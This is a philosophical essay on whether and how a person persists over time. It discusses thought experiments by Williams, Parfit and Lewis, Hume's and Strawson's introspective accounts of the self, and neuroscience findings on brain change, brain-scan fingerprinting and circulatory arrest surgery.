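In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that swaps the information in two people's brains. After A and B use it, the A-body-person has A's body with B's memories and character, and the B-body-person has B's body with A's memories and character. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that one of the two resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks A and B each to choose, on selfish grounds, who should get which.

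Suppose A asks for the money to go to the B-body-person, and the experimenter does the opposite. The B-body-person, in agony, will remember making that choice and complain that the experimenter ignored it. The A-body-person will remember asking for this outcome and be pleased. It is natural to conclude that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A chose wisely but was unlucky.

Williams then tells a different story. Someone who has you in his power announces that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten everything you now remember, including the announcement, and will have false memories of another life, which he will copy from the brain of somebody now living. This is not reassuring, because you seem to face madness as well as torture. Yet the story describes what happens to A in the machine, without mentioning what happens to B.

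To find out whether leaving B out makes the difference, Williams set out a series of cases, in each of which torture follows:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. He loses his memories and his character changes.
3. His character changes and he gains false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. The experimenter produces them by copying information from B's brain, which leaves B as he was.
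6. The experimenter also does the reverse to B.

A surely has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and none of the later changes seems to remove that reason. Case 6 differs from case 5 only in what happens to someone else. But case 6 is also the exchange that looked like a swap of bodies, and if A has swapped bodies, A should fear pain in the other body instead.

Williams's argument relies on a feature of pain. If you are afraid of heights, and learn that you will be on a mountaintop tomorrow but cured of the fear by then, you have much less to dread. A change of character doesn't reduce the pain of torture in this way. Williams therefore rejected the reply that cases in the middle are simply borderline. That reply may satisfy an onlooker, but it doesn't help A, the person facing torture, who can't expect half a pain, or a pain that is neither his nor someone else's. Williams thought it even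 worse to say that we may settle the matter by convention, as lawyers settle who owns property that has gone through a bewildering transformation.

Williams ended by admitting he did not know which choice would be wise. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, singles out his observation that the case supports the psychological view when we imagine it from outside and the bodily view when we imagine it from within. Williams was slightly more suspicious of the outside view, because the experimenter had arranged things to look like a swap. The experimenter could instead have stopped at case 5, or gone on to make two people with A's memories.

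According to a course handout by deRosset (2025), the story of the swap assumes that it is rational for A to hope that the B-body-person gets the money, and not the torture, only if A *is* the B-body-person. The story of the threat makes a similar assumption about fear. Parfit argued that someone can rationally have this kind of hope or fear for a person who will not be him. If Parfit is right, neither story shows where A goes.

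### One brain in two bodies

Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Suppose they could transplant a hemisphere instead, and that either half could sustain a whole mental life. Parfit's argument from division then goes roughly as follows:

1. If surgeons transplanted one of a patient's hemispheres and destroyed the other, the recipient would be the patient, who would have everything that matters in survival.
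2. If they transplanted both, into two bodies, the patient would be related to each recipient just as he would have been to the only one.
3. So his relation to each recipient contains everything that matters.
4. The recipients, Lefty and Righty, are two people, so the patient cannot be both of them, and nothing makes him one of them and not the other.
5. So he is neither, and what matters in survival is not identity.

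Parfit (1993) later put the central contrast more briefly, saying that identity is a one-one relation but what matters in survival need not be.

To protect their account of identity, most psychological theorists add that the chain of mental links must not branch. On this view, a patient whose brain halves are transplanted into two different bodies ceases to exist if both transplants succeed, but survives if only one does. If he wants above all to go on existing, he should ask the surgeons to destroy one half. Parfit took the oddness of this request to show that continued existence is not what the patient should want.

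One could reject the move to step 3 because what matters to the patient may depend on whether there is a second successor. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit discusses a reaction of this sort that Michael Woods suggested to him, that division may be bad because it brings too much, not because anything is missing. Parfit allowed that having two successors might not be quite as good as ordinary survival, but compared calling it death to saying that a man who marries twice remains single. His reply seems right, and it is enough for the argument, since even a fairly good outcome without identity would show that most of what matters does not require identity.

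Someone who believes that identity is a further fact can reject step 4. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm insisted that "Will I be Lefty?" has a definite yes-or-no answer, even if our usual ways of finding out all fail. On his view the argument fails, but the patient could not learn from anything anyone could observe which of the two he would be.

### Two people all along

David Lewis wanted to keep both the view that mental links are what matters in survival and the common-sense view that identity is. He was a worm theorist, meaning that he took a person to be a series of stages spread over time, and he held that the patient had been two people from the start. Lefty and Righty share all their stages up to the operation and have separate ones afterwards, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Lewis says we should count people who have shared all their stages so far as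 one, so by his count there is one person in the hospital bed before the operation.

On this account, two stages have the right mental links if and only if there is a person they both belong to. The pre-operative stage is linked to the later stages of both Righty and Lefty, and it belongs to both people. Lewis concluded that the links and identity always go together.

Parfit replied that this is the wrong kind of agreement. Suppose Lefty dies a week after the operation and Righty lives for forty years. Before the operation, Lefty's present stage is strongly linked to forty years of later stages. Lefty can therefore look forward to forty years if those links are what matters in his survival, but only a week if identity is what matters. Lewis had shown that linked stages always belong to some person in common. He needed to show that every future stage linked to Lefty's present one belongs to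 Lefty, and on his own account Righty's later stages do not.

Parfit said that we could name Lefty before the division as the one who will wake up in the left-hand bed, though this may seem unfair when two people in one bed are thinking exactly the same thoughts. He also thought it strange to count an ordinary patient as two people only because of what will happen later, as if East and West Germany had already been two nations before 1945.

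Parfit's reply succeeds against the claim that identity and what matters in survival never diverge. It is less effective against the idea of overlapping people, which a worm theorist can keep by giving up the claim that identity is what matters.

### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit's combined spectrum is a range of possible operations on Parfit himself. In the first, surgeons replace a few of his cells and a trivial part of his memories and character with copies of the film star Greta Garbo's. In each later operation they replace slightly more, until in the last they destroy everything that was his and leave a replica of Garbo. The result of the first operation is clearly Parfit, and the result of the last clearly is not.

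If there is always a definite answer to whether he survives, then somewhere along the range he must survive one case and not the next. Pollock (*Subjects, Experiences, and the Passage of Time*, doctoral thesis, University of Leeds, 2020) separates two problems with this. First, no observation could support one location for the line over another. Second, if a person's identity consists only in physical and mental facts, nothing could make it true that the line falls where it does, because neighbouring cases differ by a few cells and perhaps one vague memory. Someone who believes in souls can say that the soul leaves at that point. Parfit did not believe in souls, and concluded that in the middle cases "Will it be me?" is an empty question. He compared it to asking whether people who revive a defunct club, under its old name and rules, have restarted the old club or founded one just like it,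 a question we can be unable to answer even when we know everything that happened.

If we insist on a line between survival and death and draw it after the 5,000th of 10,000 cases, Parfit survives the 5,000th operation and the 5,001st kills him. It would be absurd for him to dread the 5,001st much more than the 5,000th, since the results are almost indistinguishable. His identity therefore cannot be what he has reason to care about, which changes very little at the line although his identity changes completely.

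Roy Sorensen objected that small differences often have large results. One more drop of rain might slow a rocket just enough for it to fall back to earth. But the crash is a separate event that the raindrop helps to cause. If reductionism is true, Parfit's survival consists in facts like those about the cells, so it is not a separate event that the last few cells bring about.

Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) gives students a harder objection. If it could be indeterminate whether I am the person who wakes up, it would be indeterminate whether I see the white room that this person sees. But it cannot be indeterminate whether I see a white room. A reductionist can answer that the person in the room clearly sees it, and that the indeterminacy is only in whether the word "I", as the patient uses it before the operation, applies to that person. This seems correct, but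 it does not resolve Williams's difficulty, because the patient still wants to know whether to expect to see the room or, in Williams's case, to feel the pain.

The spectrum doesn't show that an ordinary old woman is a borderline case of the girl she was. Its cases are alternative operations, each done suddenly, not stages in a process. In the middle case, surgeons destroy half of Parfit at once. The woman in the cell has lost more of her mind than that since the robbery, but she lost it gradually, and each month's mind grew out of the last, so the chain that the operation breaks is intact in her.

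### How close Parfit comes to the momentary view

These arguments are about which relation between earlier and later times should matter to us, and they would make little sense if only the present counted. None of them leads to the conclusion that a person exists only for a moment. Parfit held that a person continues to exist when there is mental continuity with its normal cause, the continued existence of enough of the brain, and that very few real cases leave any doubt about whether this holds.

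Parfit also departed from common sense about ordinary lives. If connectedness is a large part of what matters, it may be rational to care less about one's distant future because fewer of one's present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it, rather than because it is distant. Standard theories of rationality are based on what is best for a person over a whole life, but Parfit suggested that we also need to consider what is best from a person's present point of view. This is the closest he comes to the momentary view, though the person still has other points of view at other times.

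### Whether a life could equally be many people

Pollock objects to Parfit's division of the spectrum into three zones. Parfit held that he survives at one end and does not at the other, and that in the middle the question of whether he survives is empty. But the middle zone must have edges. If they are sharp, the original problem returns, because a few cells now separate a real answer from an empty question. If they are blurred, the blurred strips have edges too. Suppose that the middle zone covers 1,000 cases and each strip is a tenth as wide as what it borders. The strips are 100 cases wide, then ten, then one, and after that there is a sharp line between neighbouring cases. Pollock avoids this line by extending Parfit's view of the middle zone to the whole spectrum, so that the question is empty everywhere.

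Since people are always changing in some respect, it is always an empty question whether anyone has lasted from one time to another. Calling someone a series of momentary people is just as accurate as calling them one person who persists. Pollock borrows an account of such questions from Theodore Sider, the stage theorist. Whether a castaway like Robinson Crusoe counts as a bachelor depends on whether "bachelor" means any unmarried man or only an eligible one. Neither meaning fits the structure of the world better, so a dispute about whether Crusoe is a bachelor is only verbal. Pollock believes that "same person" is like "bachelor" in this respect, and accepts that "same river", "same tree" and "same nation" are too.

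One problem with the argument about edges is that it also applies to questions with clear answers. Heaps of sand also have a middle zone with edges that are hard to describe. By the same reasoning, it would be an empty question whether a single grain is a heap, and whether Parfit survives as a replica of Garbo with nothing of his own left. Pollock says in a footnote that a rival meaning doesn't count if it would be too alien to serve the purposes for which we use the word. A meaning on which Parfit survives being completely destroyed and replaced by a copy of Garbo looks too alien. If we exclude it, the question has a real answer at the far end of the spectrum, and the problem of the edges comes back. Perhaps nobody has a good theory of vague boundaries, as Parfit himself thought.

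The claim that a person lasts only an instant could be true even if this argument for it fails. An imaginary community might describe its members this way. To run a court or keep a promise, they would need a word for the whole causally linked series of momentary people, and they would have to use it almost everywhere we use "person". Their description would then contain the same information as ours and would plausibly be no less accurate.

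But this does not support the momentary view, which holds that *strictly* nobody lasts. If the two descriptions are equally accurate, the claim that the woman in the cell is someone new is no more strictly true than the claim that she is the robber. And although we could have used the words "same person" differently, as we could most words, in English as we speak it she is the same person as the robber.

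Williams's complaint about convention also applies to Pollock's thesis. If the thesis is right, "you will suffer" and "someone else will suffer" would be equally good descriptions of what awaits a man who will be tortured tomorrow. This would be true every day of his life, not just when a surgeon is involved. Pollock thinks people should give up some of their attitudes towards themselves because these depend on a mistaken idea of the self. If fear of one's own future pain is one of them, it is hard to see how anyone could give it up.

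## What people find when they attend to their own experience

Besides imagining surgery, we can investigate whether a person lasts by attending to our own minds and looking for something that stays the same while our thoughts change. The Scottish philosopher David Hume tried this in the 1730s and found no such thing. Later philosophers have used the same method to ask whether experience flows or comes in short pieces, and psychologists have tried to measure how long the pieces last.

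### Hume's search for a self

Hume's *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argues against philosophers who say that we are always conscious of a self that stays the same all our lives. Hume held that every genuine idea comes from an impression, such as a sensation or an emotion. The idea of a lasting self would have to come from an impression that never changed, and no impression is like that. When he looked for this self, he always found some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and he wrote that "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception". He concluded that people are bundles of constantly changing perceptions. In sound sleep he had no perceptions, and he accepted that he could then "truly be said not to exist".

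Hume thought we believe in a lasting self because the imagination moves easily along a series of things that resemble or cause one another, and mistakes the series for a single thing. For the same reason, we call a ship the same ship after carpenters have replaced much of it. He compared the mind to a republic, which can change its members, laws and constitution and still be the same republic. The chain of causes also reaches further back than memory. Few of his contemporaries could say what they had done on 11 March 1719, he pointed out, but they didn't conclude that someone else had lived through that day. By this everyday standard, a woman who has forgotten robbing a shop is still the robber, though Hume called the identity we ascribe to minds "fictitious".

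That last claim comes from an assumption about identity, not from looking inward. Hume assumed that a thing keeps its identity, strictly speaking, only if it never changes, so a lump of matter that loses a tiny piece becomes a different lump. The Buddhist argument that everything is momentary relies on a similar assumption. Someone who thinks one woman can have dark hair at 20 and grey hair at 60 can accept everything Hume observed and still reject his conclusion. Hume's search also had little chance of finding a lasting self, because each look takes place at one time. Even if he had found something besides perceptions, he would have needed memory to tell whether it was the same thing he had found the day before.

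Hume soon became dissatisfied for another reason. In an Appendix of 1740, included in Hume's *Selections on Personal Identity*, he wrote that he was lost in a "labyrinth" and could neither correct his opinions nor make them consistent. He still saw no reason to believe in a self beyond perceptions. He asked readers to imagine a mind simpler than an oyster's, with a single perception such as thirst. He argued that we conceive only the thirst, not anything that has it, and that adding more perceptions would not change this.

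Hume couldn't explain how perceptions come to form one mind. He could not give up either of two principles: that distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and that the mind never perceives a real connection between distinct existences. These don't contradict each other, but together they seem to leave nothing that could unite perceptions into one mind. Scholars disagree about what troubled him. One plausible diagnosis is that his account of the imagination assumes what it should explain, because an imagination can move along a series of perceptions only if they are already in the same mind. My thirst may resemble yours more closely than it resembles my last thought, yet I am not tempted to put yours in my series.

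According to *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections*, six years later Hume called Lord Kames's treatment of the subject more satisfactory than anything that had occurred to him. Kames claimed to perceive directly the principle joining all the thoughts and actions of his life, which is what Hume had said he could not find.

### Strawson's many selves

The British philosopher Galen Strawson agrees with Hume that introspection reveals no lasting self, but he thinks it does reveal real but very short-lived selves. In "The Sense of the Self" (*London Review of Books*, 1996), he reports that when he is alone and thinking, his consciousness keeps stopping and starting again. He calls it "a series of comings-to", and thinks the unbroken stretches last a few seconds at most. We overlook the gaps, much as we overlook our own blinks, because our surroundings are steady. For example, he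 looks up at the rain on the window and back at the page, still holding the same pen, and doesn't notice how broken his thinking has been.

Strawson has no doubt that he has lasted as a human being, but when he thinks of himself as an inner subject of experience, he feels "continually new". While writing in January, he was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March, yet it seemed plainly false to him that the inner subject who was worrying would be the one to give it. He attributed the anxiety to an inborn instinct for self-preservation.

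Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004) turned this into a distinction between two kinds of people. Diachronics naturally feel that their present self existed long ago and will still exist years from now. Episodics don't, although they know they have a past as human beings. But an Episodic may still feel that an embarrassing event really happened to them, and a Diachronic may feel no link to something they remember well. Strawson assumes the difference is largely genetic and suspects Episodics are less common.

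Episodic people can still remember their past. Strawson remembers falling out of a boat "from the inside", with the water rushing up towards him. But he has no sense that the self now remembering the fall was there when it happened, and he thinks it literally wasn't.

His argument for this last claim is metaphysical. Thomas Nagel sets it out in the London Review of Books' *The I in Me*, a review of Strawson's book *Selves*, and it goes roughly like this:

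1. Every experience is an experience for some subject.
2. At any one time the subject is single. One subject hears the Schubert, watches the sunset, tastes the wine and wonders where the car keys are.
3. What makes it single is that these things are experienced together. So if it lasts, that must also be because earlier and later things are experienced together, and neither a persisting brain nor a soul would be enough.
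4. Things are experienced together only within a "lived present" of less than a second.
5. So there is no reason to think that any self lasts longer than that.

The self Strawson describes doesn't know French or how to make an omelette. He says the human being knows these things and the brain stores them. His self is therefore an occurrent state, while the stored states belong to something that lasts for decades. Nagel thinks this is more naturally described as the view that there are no selves, only lasting human beings with changing experiences. If Nagel is right, Strawson hasn't shown that a person exists only for a moment.

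The third step is the doubtful one, because what makes something a single thing at one time need not be what makes it last. Musicians form one orchestra during a concert partly by playing together, but the orchestra still exists between concerts. Strawson can reply that an orchestra's members persist between concerts, while a self consists only of consciousness. But that is a theory about what selves are, and the gaps he notices in his thinking don't establish it. Nagel rejects the conclusion but admits that he has no theory to replace it.

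### Guilt without the sense of having been there

If Strawson is right about Episodics, some people could clearly remember committing a crime and still feel that someone else had done it. Strawson denies that such people would have a weak conscience, and says that Episodics are no less capable of loyalty, love and friendship than anyone else. He accepts that his past actions have a special moral and emotional relevance to him now. They can affect how he acts without his dwelling on them, just as years of practice shape a musician's playing even if the musician remembers none of it.

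The comparison with a musician's practice explains how an Episodic can become a better person. It explains less clearly how an Episodic can feel guilty, since practice involves nothing to apologize for. Strawson says that even when a memory embarrasses him, he has no sense that his present self had the remembered experience. Nagel finds this hard to imagine, and says that any guilt or shame Strawson feels about the past must be very different from Nagel's own.

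*Spectator to One's Own Life* goes further, arguing that Strawson's case rests on his report of his own experience, and that the life he describes would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity. The claim about fragmentation looks overstated, since Strawson makes plans and worries about his lectures. The claim about integrity is stronger if integrity includes standing by what one has done *as* one's own. But an Episodic robber could still say, "The human being I am did that, so I must repay the shop." The robber would be judging this rather than feeling it, but many people keep promises they no longer feel attached to, and we don't usually say they lack integrity.

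Stokes objects instead, in *What's Missing in Episodic Selfhood?*, that Strawson clearly describes what it is like to be Episodic but can't describe what it is like to feel that one was there in the past. If that feeling is what makes remorse so painful, Strawson isn't well placed to say how much an Episodic lacks.

### Hearing one note give way to another

The American psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that consciousness does not appear to itself "chopped up in bits", and he compared it to a stream. He also popularised the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time we seem to experience all at once, unlike the strict present, which has no length. When a friend waves, we seem to see her arm moving, rather than to work out that it has moved from where we remember it.

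The philosopher Barry Dainton has developed this into a theory of how experience holds together. *Physical time within human time* (Dainton, 2023) gives the example of three quick notes, C, D and E. A listener hears C giving way to D and then D giving way to E. On Dainton's view these are two overlapping specious presents, and a single experience of D belongs to both, connecting C and E even though they are never heard together.

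Being experienced together is therefore not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) points out that if it were, you would now be directly experiencing what you saw and heard when you woke up this morning. The overlapping presents form a chain, much like Parfit's psychological continuity. A stream of this kind could connect the experiences of a whole waking day, but not those of one day to the next across dreamless sleep. It therefore supports at most the "day-person", and Dainton's theory of the stream needs some addition to explain how people survive the night.

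Defenders of the rival "snapshot" view hold that experience is a rapid series of still moments. Dainton asks us to imagine five people in a line with their eyes closed, facing a tennis match. Each in turn opens their eyes for an instant. Between them, they have five successive experiences of the match, but nobody experiences the ball moving. He thinks a mind made of snapshots would not experience motion either.

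Philippe Chuard, who defends the snapshot view, replies that someone who has all five glimpses, remembers the earlier ones and can't detect the tiny gaps between them would *seem* to see the ball move. On a third view, the retentional view, each moment of consciousness contains a trace of what has just happened, so a single moment contains the whole sense of succession.

Defenders of the momentary view have to explain why life doesn't feel momentary, and this dispute affects whether they can. If the snapshot or the retentional account is right, an instantaneous person could have the feeling of flow. If Dainton is right, hearing C give way to D takes time, and anything that hears it must last at least that long.

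### How long an experienced moment lasts

Psychologists have tried to measure the specious present, with results that differ by a factor of about a hundred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, two very brief stimuli must be about 30 milliseconds apart for people to notice that one came after the other. White (2020), in *The perceived present*, argues that the present is a kind of store in which perceptual information stays marked as "present" for at most about a tenth of a second. Gruber, Block and Montemayor (2022), in *Physical Time Within Human Time*, note estimates from half a second to seven seconds and favour about three seconds, roughly the length of the opening four notes of Beethoven's Fifth.

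| What the figure describes | Duration |
|---|---|
| Gap needed to notice that one brief stimulus followed another | 0.03 seconds |
| Longest time information stays marked as "present" (White) | 0.1 seconds |
| Longest change people take in as a whole (Vittorio Benussi's experiments, early 20th century) | 0.75 seconds |
| Length of the specious present, from introspection (Dainton) | 1 second or less |
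| Longest stretch over which people hear identical clicks as a group | 2.5 seconds |
| Average time before an ambiguous drawing of a cube seems to flip | 2.0 to 3.2 seconds |

There is extensive evidence for a window of two to three seconds. People reproduce the length of a sound accurately up to about that limit and much less accurately beyond it. They also tap in time with a beat most accurately when the beats are no more than three seconds apart. *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences* suggests that a window of this length helps viewers form a stable picture of complicated events. But none of these tasks directly tests how much change people experience as a whole. Dainton suggests clapping three times, a second apart, and asking whether you still hear the first clap when the third one sounds. Most people would probably say no, in which case the three-second window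 reflects how the brain groups events rather than how long an experience lasts.

In *Time consciousness*, Kent and Wittmann (2021) put the length of the experienced moment anywhere from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. They report a debate about whether the various results come from several mechanisms with different durations. *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* says that the subjective present has no fixed period, and that researchers have questioned whether flips in how people see an ambiguous cube reveal any rhythm in perception.

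This is awkward for anyone who wants to identify a self with one experienced moment. Strawson has suggested that the lived present lasts about 0.3 seconds. A 16-hour day would contain 192,000 selves of that length end to end, or 19,200 if each lasted three seconds. The experiments don't show which number is right, because they time how people group clicks, flashes and pictures. A limit on grouping also doesn't mean that anything ends when the limit is reached, since the next group may overlap with the last, as Dainton's specious presents do.

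### From the experience to the person

Strawson considers the objection that he produces the breaks in his experience by looking for them. He answers that people sometimes notice breaks without looking, but admits that the question is in a sense undecidable, since we would have to observe our experience while it was unobserved. Philosophy Now's *The Subject of Experience by Galen Strawson* quotes him as saying that the gaps "are not usually phenomenologically apparent". If so, experience ordinarily seems more like James's stream than a series of returns to consciousness, and the claim that it is really full of gaps needs support from outside introspection, which brain recordings might provide.

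Even if he is right about the gaps in consciousness, they would show that a person is short-lived only if a person were nothing but consciousness. A lighthouse is dark between flashes, but nobody concludes that each flash comes from a new lighthouse.

The feeling of having been there in the past doesn't prove that someone was, since a newly made replacement with the same apparent memories would have it too. Like a robber's fingerprints, the feeling is good evidence of who someone is, but it isn't what makes them the same person.

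Strawson's division of people into Diachronics and Episodics makes it particularly hard to answer the question from experience. If sincere reports settled how long a person lasts, Diachronics would last for decades and Episodics for less than a second. Hume came close to allowing this when he said that someone who perceived a simple and continuing self might be right, and that the two of them would then be "essentially different". Strawson rejects this. He thinks that the sense of being new each time is available to everyone, but that habits of thought hide it from many people. A Diachronic can just as easily say that habits of thought, or a poor memory, have hidden Strawson's continuity from him, and neither of them can settle the matter by looking inward again.

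## What changes in the brain from moment to moment and what stays

Introspection can't settle how long a person lasts, so it is natural to look at the brain. How fast the brain changes depends on which feature one measures. Brain recordings show constant change, which seems to favour the momentary view, but some features hardly change in a lifetime.

### From a thousandth of a second to a lifetime

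The electrical impulse that a nerve cell sends to other nerve cells lasts about a thousandth of a second. When very many of these cells are active together, electrodes on the scalp can record the voltages as an electroencephalogram (EEG). The pattern of voltages across the head tends to keep one shape for about a tenth of a second before changing to another. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together, and these networks form and break up over several seconds.

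The connections between neurons change much more slowly. Many of them end on tiny protrusions called spines, which researchers can watch through a window in a living mouse's skull. Estimates of the share of spines that survive a month in an adult mouse's cortex range from about half to 96%. The estimates differ partly because experimenters look at different regions and open the skull in different ways.

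Most neurons last for life. Nuclear bomb tests in the 1950s and early 1960s roughly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and a cell's DNA preserves the level from when the cell formed. Jonas Frisén's group in Stockholm used this to date cells from people who had died, and found that neurons in the cerebral cortex were about as old as the people. Researchers still disagree about whether adults grow new neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Even neurons that last for life replace most of their proteins within weeks or months.

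| Feature | Roughly how long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Impulse in one neuron | 0.001 seconds |
| Pattern of voltages across the scalp | 0.1 seconds |
| Network of regions active together | Several seconds |
| Connection between two neurons | Days to a lifetime |
| Most neurons in the cortex | A lifetime |

The woman in the cell therefore has largely the neurons that the robber had, though many of the connections between them are new.

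Experiments on mice suggest that a lasting memory often doesn't depend on a lasting set of active cells. Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In 2013, Yaniv Ziv, Mark Schnitzer and colleagues followed thousands of hippocampal neurons for weeks while mice repeatedly explored a familiar place. A different set of cells represented the place each day, and any two days' sets shared only about 15 to 25% of their cells. The shared cells kept their preferred spots, which was enough to preserve an accurate map. In 2017, Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues reported similar changes in another part of the brain in mice that had already learned to run a virtual maze.

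In animals, the set of neurons that responds to a familiar place or stimulus can change over days or weeks, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Some of this drift may reflect small changes in the animals' behaviour, or the difficulty of finding the same cell again under a microscope. Nobody has followed thousands of single neurons for weeks in a human being.

Representational drift matters to any theory on which a person is a set of stored states. If a stored state is a particular set of cells responding in a particular way, part of it lasts only days, even when the animal has forgotten nothing. If it is what the animal knows, such as the way through a maze, it lasts much longer. Psychological theories of identity define stored states in the second way, so drift doesn't undermine them. It does make a change in brain activity weaker evidence that the mind has changed.

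### Picking one brain out of a crowd

At a coarser scale, each person's brain activity has a recognisable pattern. To find it, researchers divide an fMRI scan into regions and calculate how closely the activity of each region follows that of every other. With 268 regions, a common choice, each scan gives 35,778 numbers, one for each pair of regions. They then compare one scan with a collection of scans made on another day and pick the most similar one.

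Finn and colleagues made this method famous in 2015. PsyPost's *Brain activity is as unique and identifying as a fingerprint* reports that they used scans of 126 people, each scanned twice at rest and four times during a mental task. According to Preti, Van De Ville and Amico (2025), they identified people correctly more than 90% of the time when comparing two resting scans, and between 54% and 87% of the time when tasks were involved. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

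More recent studies have matched people to their scans more accurately. Larabi, Gell and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially localized fMRI metrics as predictive and highly distinct state-independent fingerprints*, used nine scans from each of 399 unrelated people, taken within two days. They matched every person correctly between the two resting scans. When at least one of the scans was taken during a task, matching by connectivity succeeded 84% of the time on average, while matching by how closely neighbouring points within a small region fluctuate together succeeded 100% of the time.

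The pattern weakens slowly over time. Jalbrzikowski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults is similar*, scanned 140 people aged 12 to 30. Two scans of the same person were more alike than scans of two different people in about 97% of comparisons when the person's scans were taken on the same day, and in about 91% when they were taken a year and a half apart. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* found that adults were identifiable at every age from 18 to 89. Nobody has tested an interval as long as the one between the robbery and the arrest, since fMRI dates only from the early 1990s.

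Researchers can identify a person from a single frame of a brain scan. In *The individuality of single-frame functional brain connectivity*, McIntyre, Shappell and colleagues (2026) analyzed frames lasting about two seconds from ten people, each scanned in ten sessions. No two frames were the same, but frames from the same person tended to resemble one another. When the researchers divided the cortex into 1,000 regions, they matched 97.4% of frames to the right person, compared with 10% expected by chance. With 100 regions, they matched 57.4%. Accuracy was lower in groups of 100 and 173 people, but still above chance.

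The result doesn't quite show that two seconds of brain activity are enough to identify someone. The researchers had filtered out fluctuations faster than about one every 12 seconds, so each frame carries information from the frames around it. They also accept that each frame may reflect a person's long-term average pattern rather than a distinctive momentary state.

### From a match to the same person

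A match of this kind shows that two scans are alike. The woman's friends would have similar evidence if they recognised her voice. A match doesn't prove that the scans are of one person, because different people can have similar scans and one person's scans can differ.

Identical twins can have similar brains and still be different people. In *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, Ribeiro, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) matched 97.8% of 380 people to their own brain scans. When they left out each person's own scans, the closest match for an identical twin was the other twin 57.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% for non-identical twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case, an imaginary machine that assembles a perfect copy of whoever steps into it. The copy's brain would match the original person's brain more closely than that brain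 would match its own scan from the day before, yet the copy would have existed for only a few minutes.

Newborn babies remain the same individuals even when two scans of their brains look quite different. *The developing brain structural and functional connectome fingerprint* reports on premature babies whom researchers scanned twice in the weeks around birth. The researchers could identify 62% of them by the pattern of physical connections, but only 10% had a pattern of activity that was more like their own in the other scan than like other babies'.

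Using these studies as evidence that people persist over time is also circular. To say that a match is correct, researchers must already know who was in the scanner each time, and they know this from names and appointments. They assume that people persist and measure how well scans can track them. Someone who thinks a person is just their present mental state can accept every accuracy figure and say that Tuesday's brain resembles Monday's because Monday's caused it.

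To get from the scans to the conclusion that it is the same person, one needs an argument like this:

1. The two scans are more alike than either is like anybody else's.
2. In practice, scans that are this much alike come from one lasting brain.
3. So one brain produced both scans.
4. A person lasts exactly as long as their brain does, or as long as some part or capacity of it does.
5. So the scans are of one person.

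Experiments support the first claim, but they support the second only for someone who already believes that brains last. The fourth is philosophical, and more accurate scans would not make it any more or less likely. A person might be a soul that moves from one brain to another, or a chain of memories that could in principle be transferred to another brain.

A match also gives little information about what is in the mind. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, found that 40 of 64,620 connections could be enough to identify people, and that no particular connections were necessary. Because fMRI measures blood oxygen, some of what makes a scan distinctive may come from the blood vessels. The woman in the cell could have given up every opinion she held at 20 and still be recognisable from a brain scan.

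### When the recording goes flat

If a person is just their present mental state, it matters whether they are always in one. General anaesthesia is the first test. Anaesthetics replace the brain's fast, irregular rhythms with large slow waves, and at high doses with bursts of activity separated by flat stretches lasting several seconds. Patients usually remember nothing of the operation, but they wake with the memories they had before it.

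In some heart operations, surgeons have to stop the circulation altogether to repair the aorta, the body's main artery. They first cool the patient to about 20 °C, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* gives a safe time of 20 to 30 minutes at that temperature.

Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, studied 36 patients undergoing this procedure, whose lowest temperature averaged 19.7 °C. Because of equipment failures, only nine had usable EEGs. While circulation was stopped, the EEG was flat in six patients and showed slow delta waves, which are typical of deep sleep, in three. In the five minutes after circulation restarted, all nine EEGs were flat.

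Thirty-five of the 36 patients, including at least eight of the nine with flat EEGs, gave an interview, typically six days after the operation. The researchers interviewed patients only once they had passed a short test of mental functioning, which in its standard form asks for the patient's date of birth and the year the First World War began. The researchers didn't otherwise test old memories. But if a flat EEG meant that people's memories had been erased, surgeons would have noticed long ago, because patients would not recognise their families.

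A flat EEG doesn't prove that the brain is inactive. The electrodes were on a strip across the forehead, which can't detect activity deep in the brain. According to the same work on aortic surgery, 75 to 88% of patients still have some electrical activity at 20 °C, and surgeons would have to cool them to 12.7 °C to silence it in more than 95% of patients. Anaesthetic drugs are probably part of the reason the recordings of Ross and colleagues were flatter.

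Ross and colleagues suggest that some consciousness may have remained. During the operation they played the words "apple", "pear" and "banana" to patients through headphones. No one remembered hearing the words, but three of the 35 patients named all of them when asked for the first fruits that came to mind. This is weak evidence, since those are among the first fruits most people would think of.

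On the occurrent reading, then, the patient probably ceases to exist during the operation, and someone new wakes up with her memories. Dreamless sleep already raised this problem, but a sleeping brain is still active, so a defender of the occurrent reading could hope that some faint experience continues through the night. That hope is much less plausible when the brain is silent.

The defender might say instead that a person can stop existing and start again, as a football match stops at half-time and resumes. But something has to make the second half part of the same match. In the patient's case, the only plausible candidates are her stored memories and plans, or the brain that holds them. If either of these makes her the same person, her occurrent states do not.

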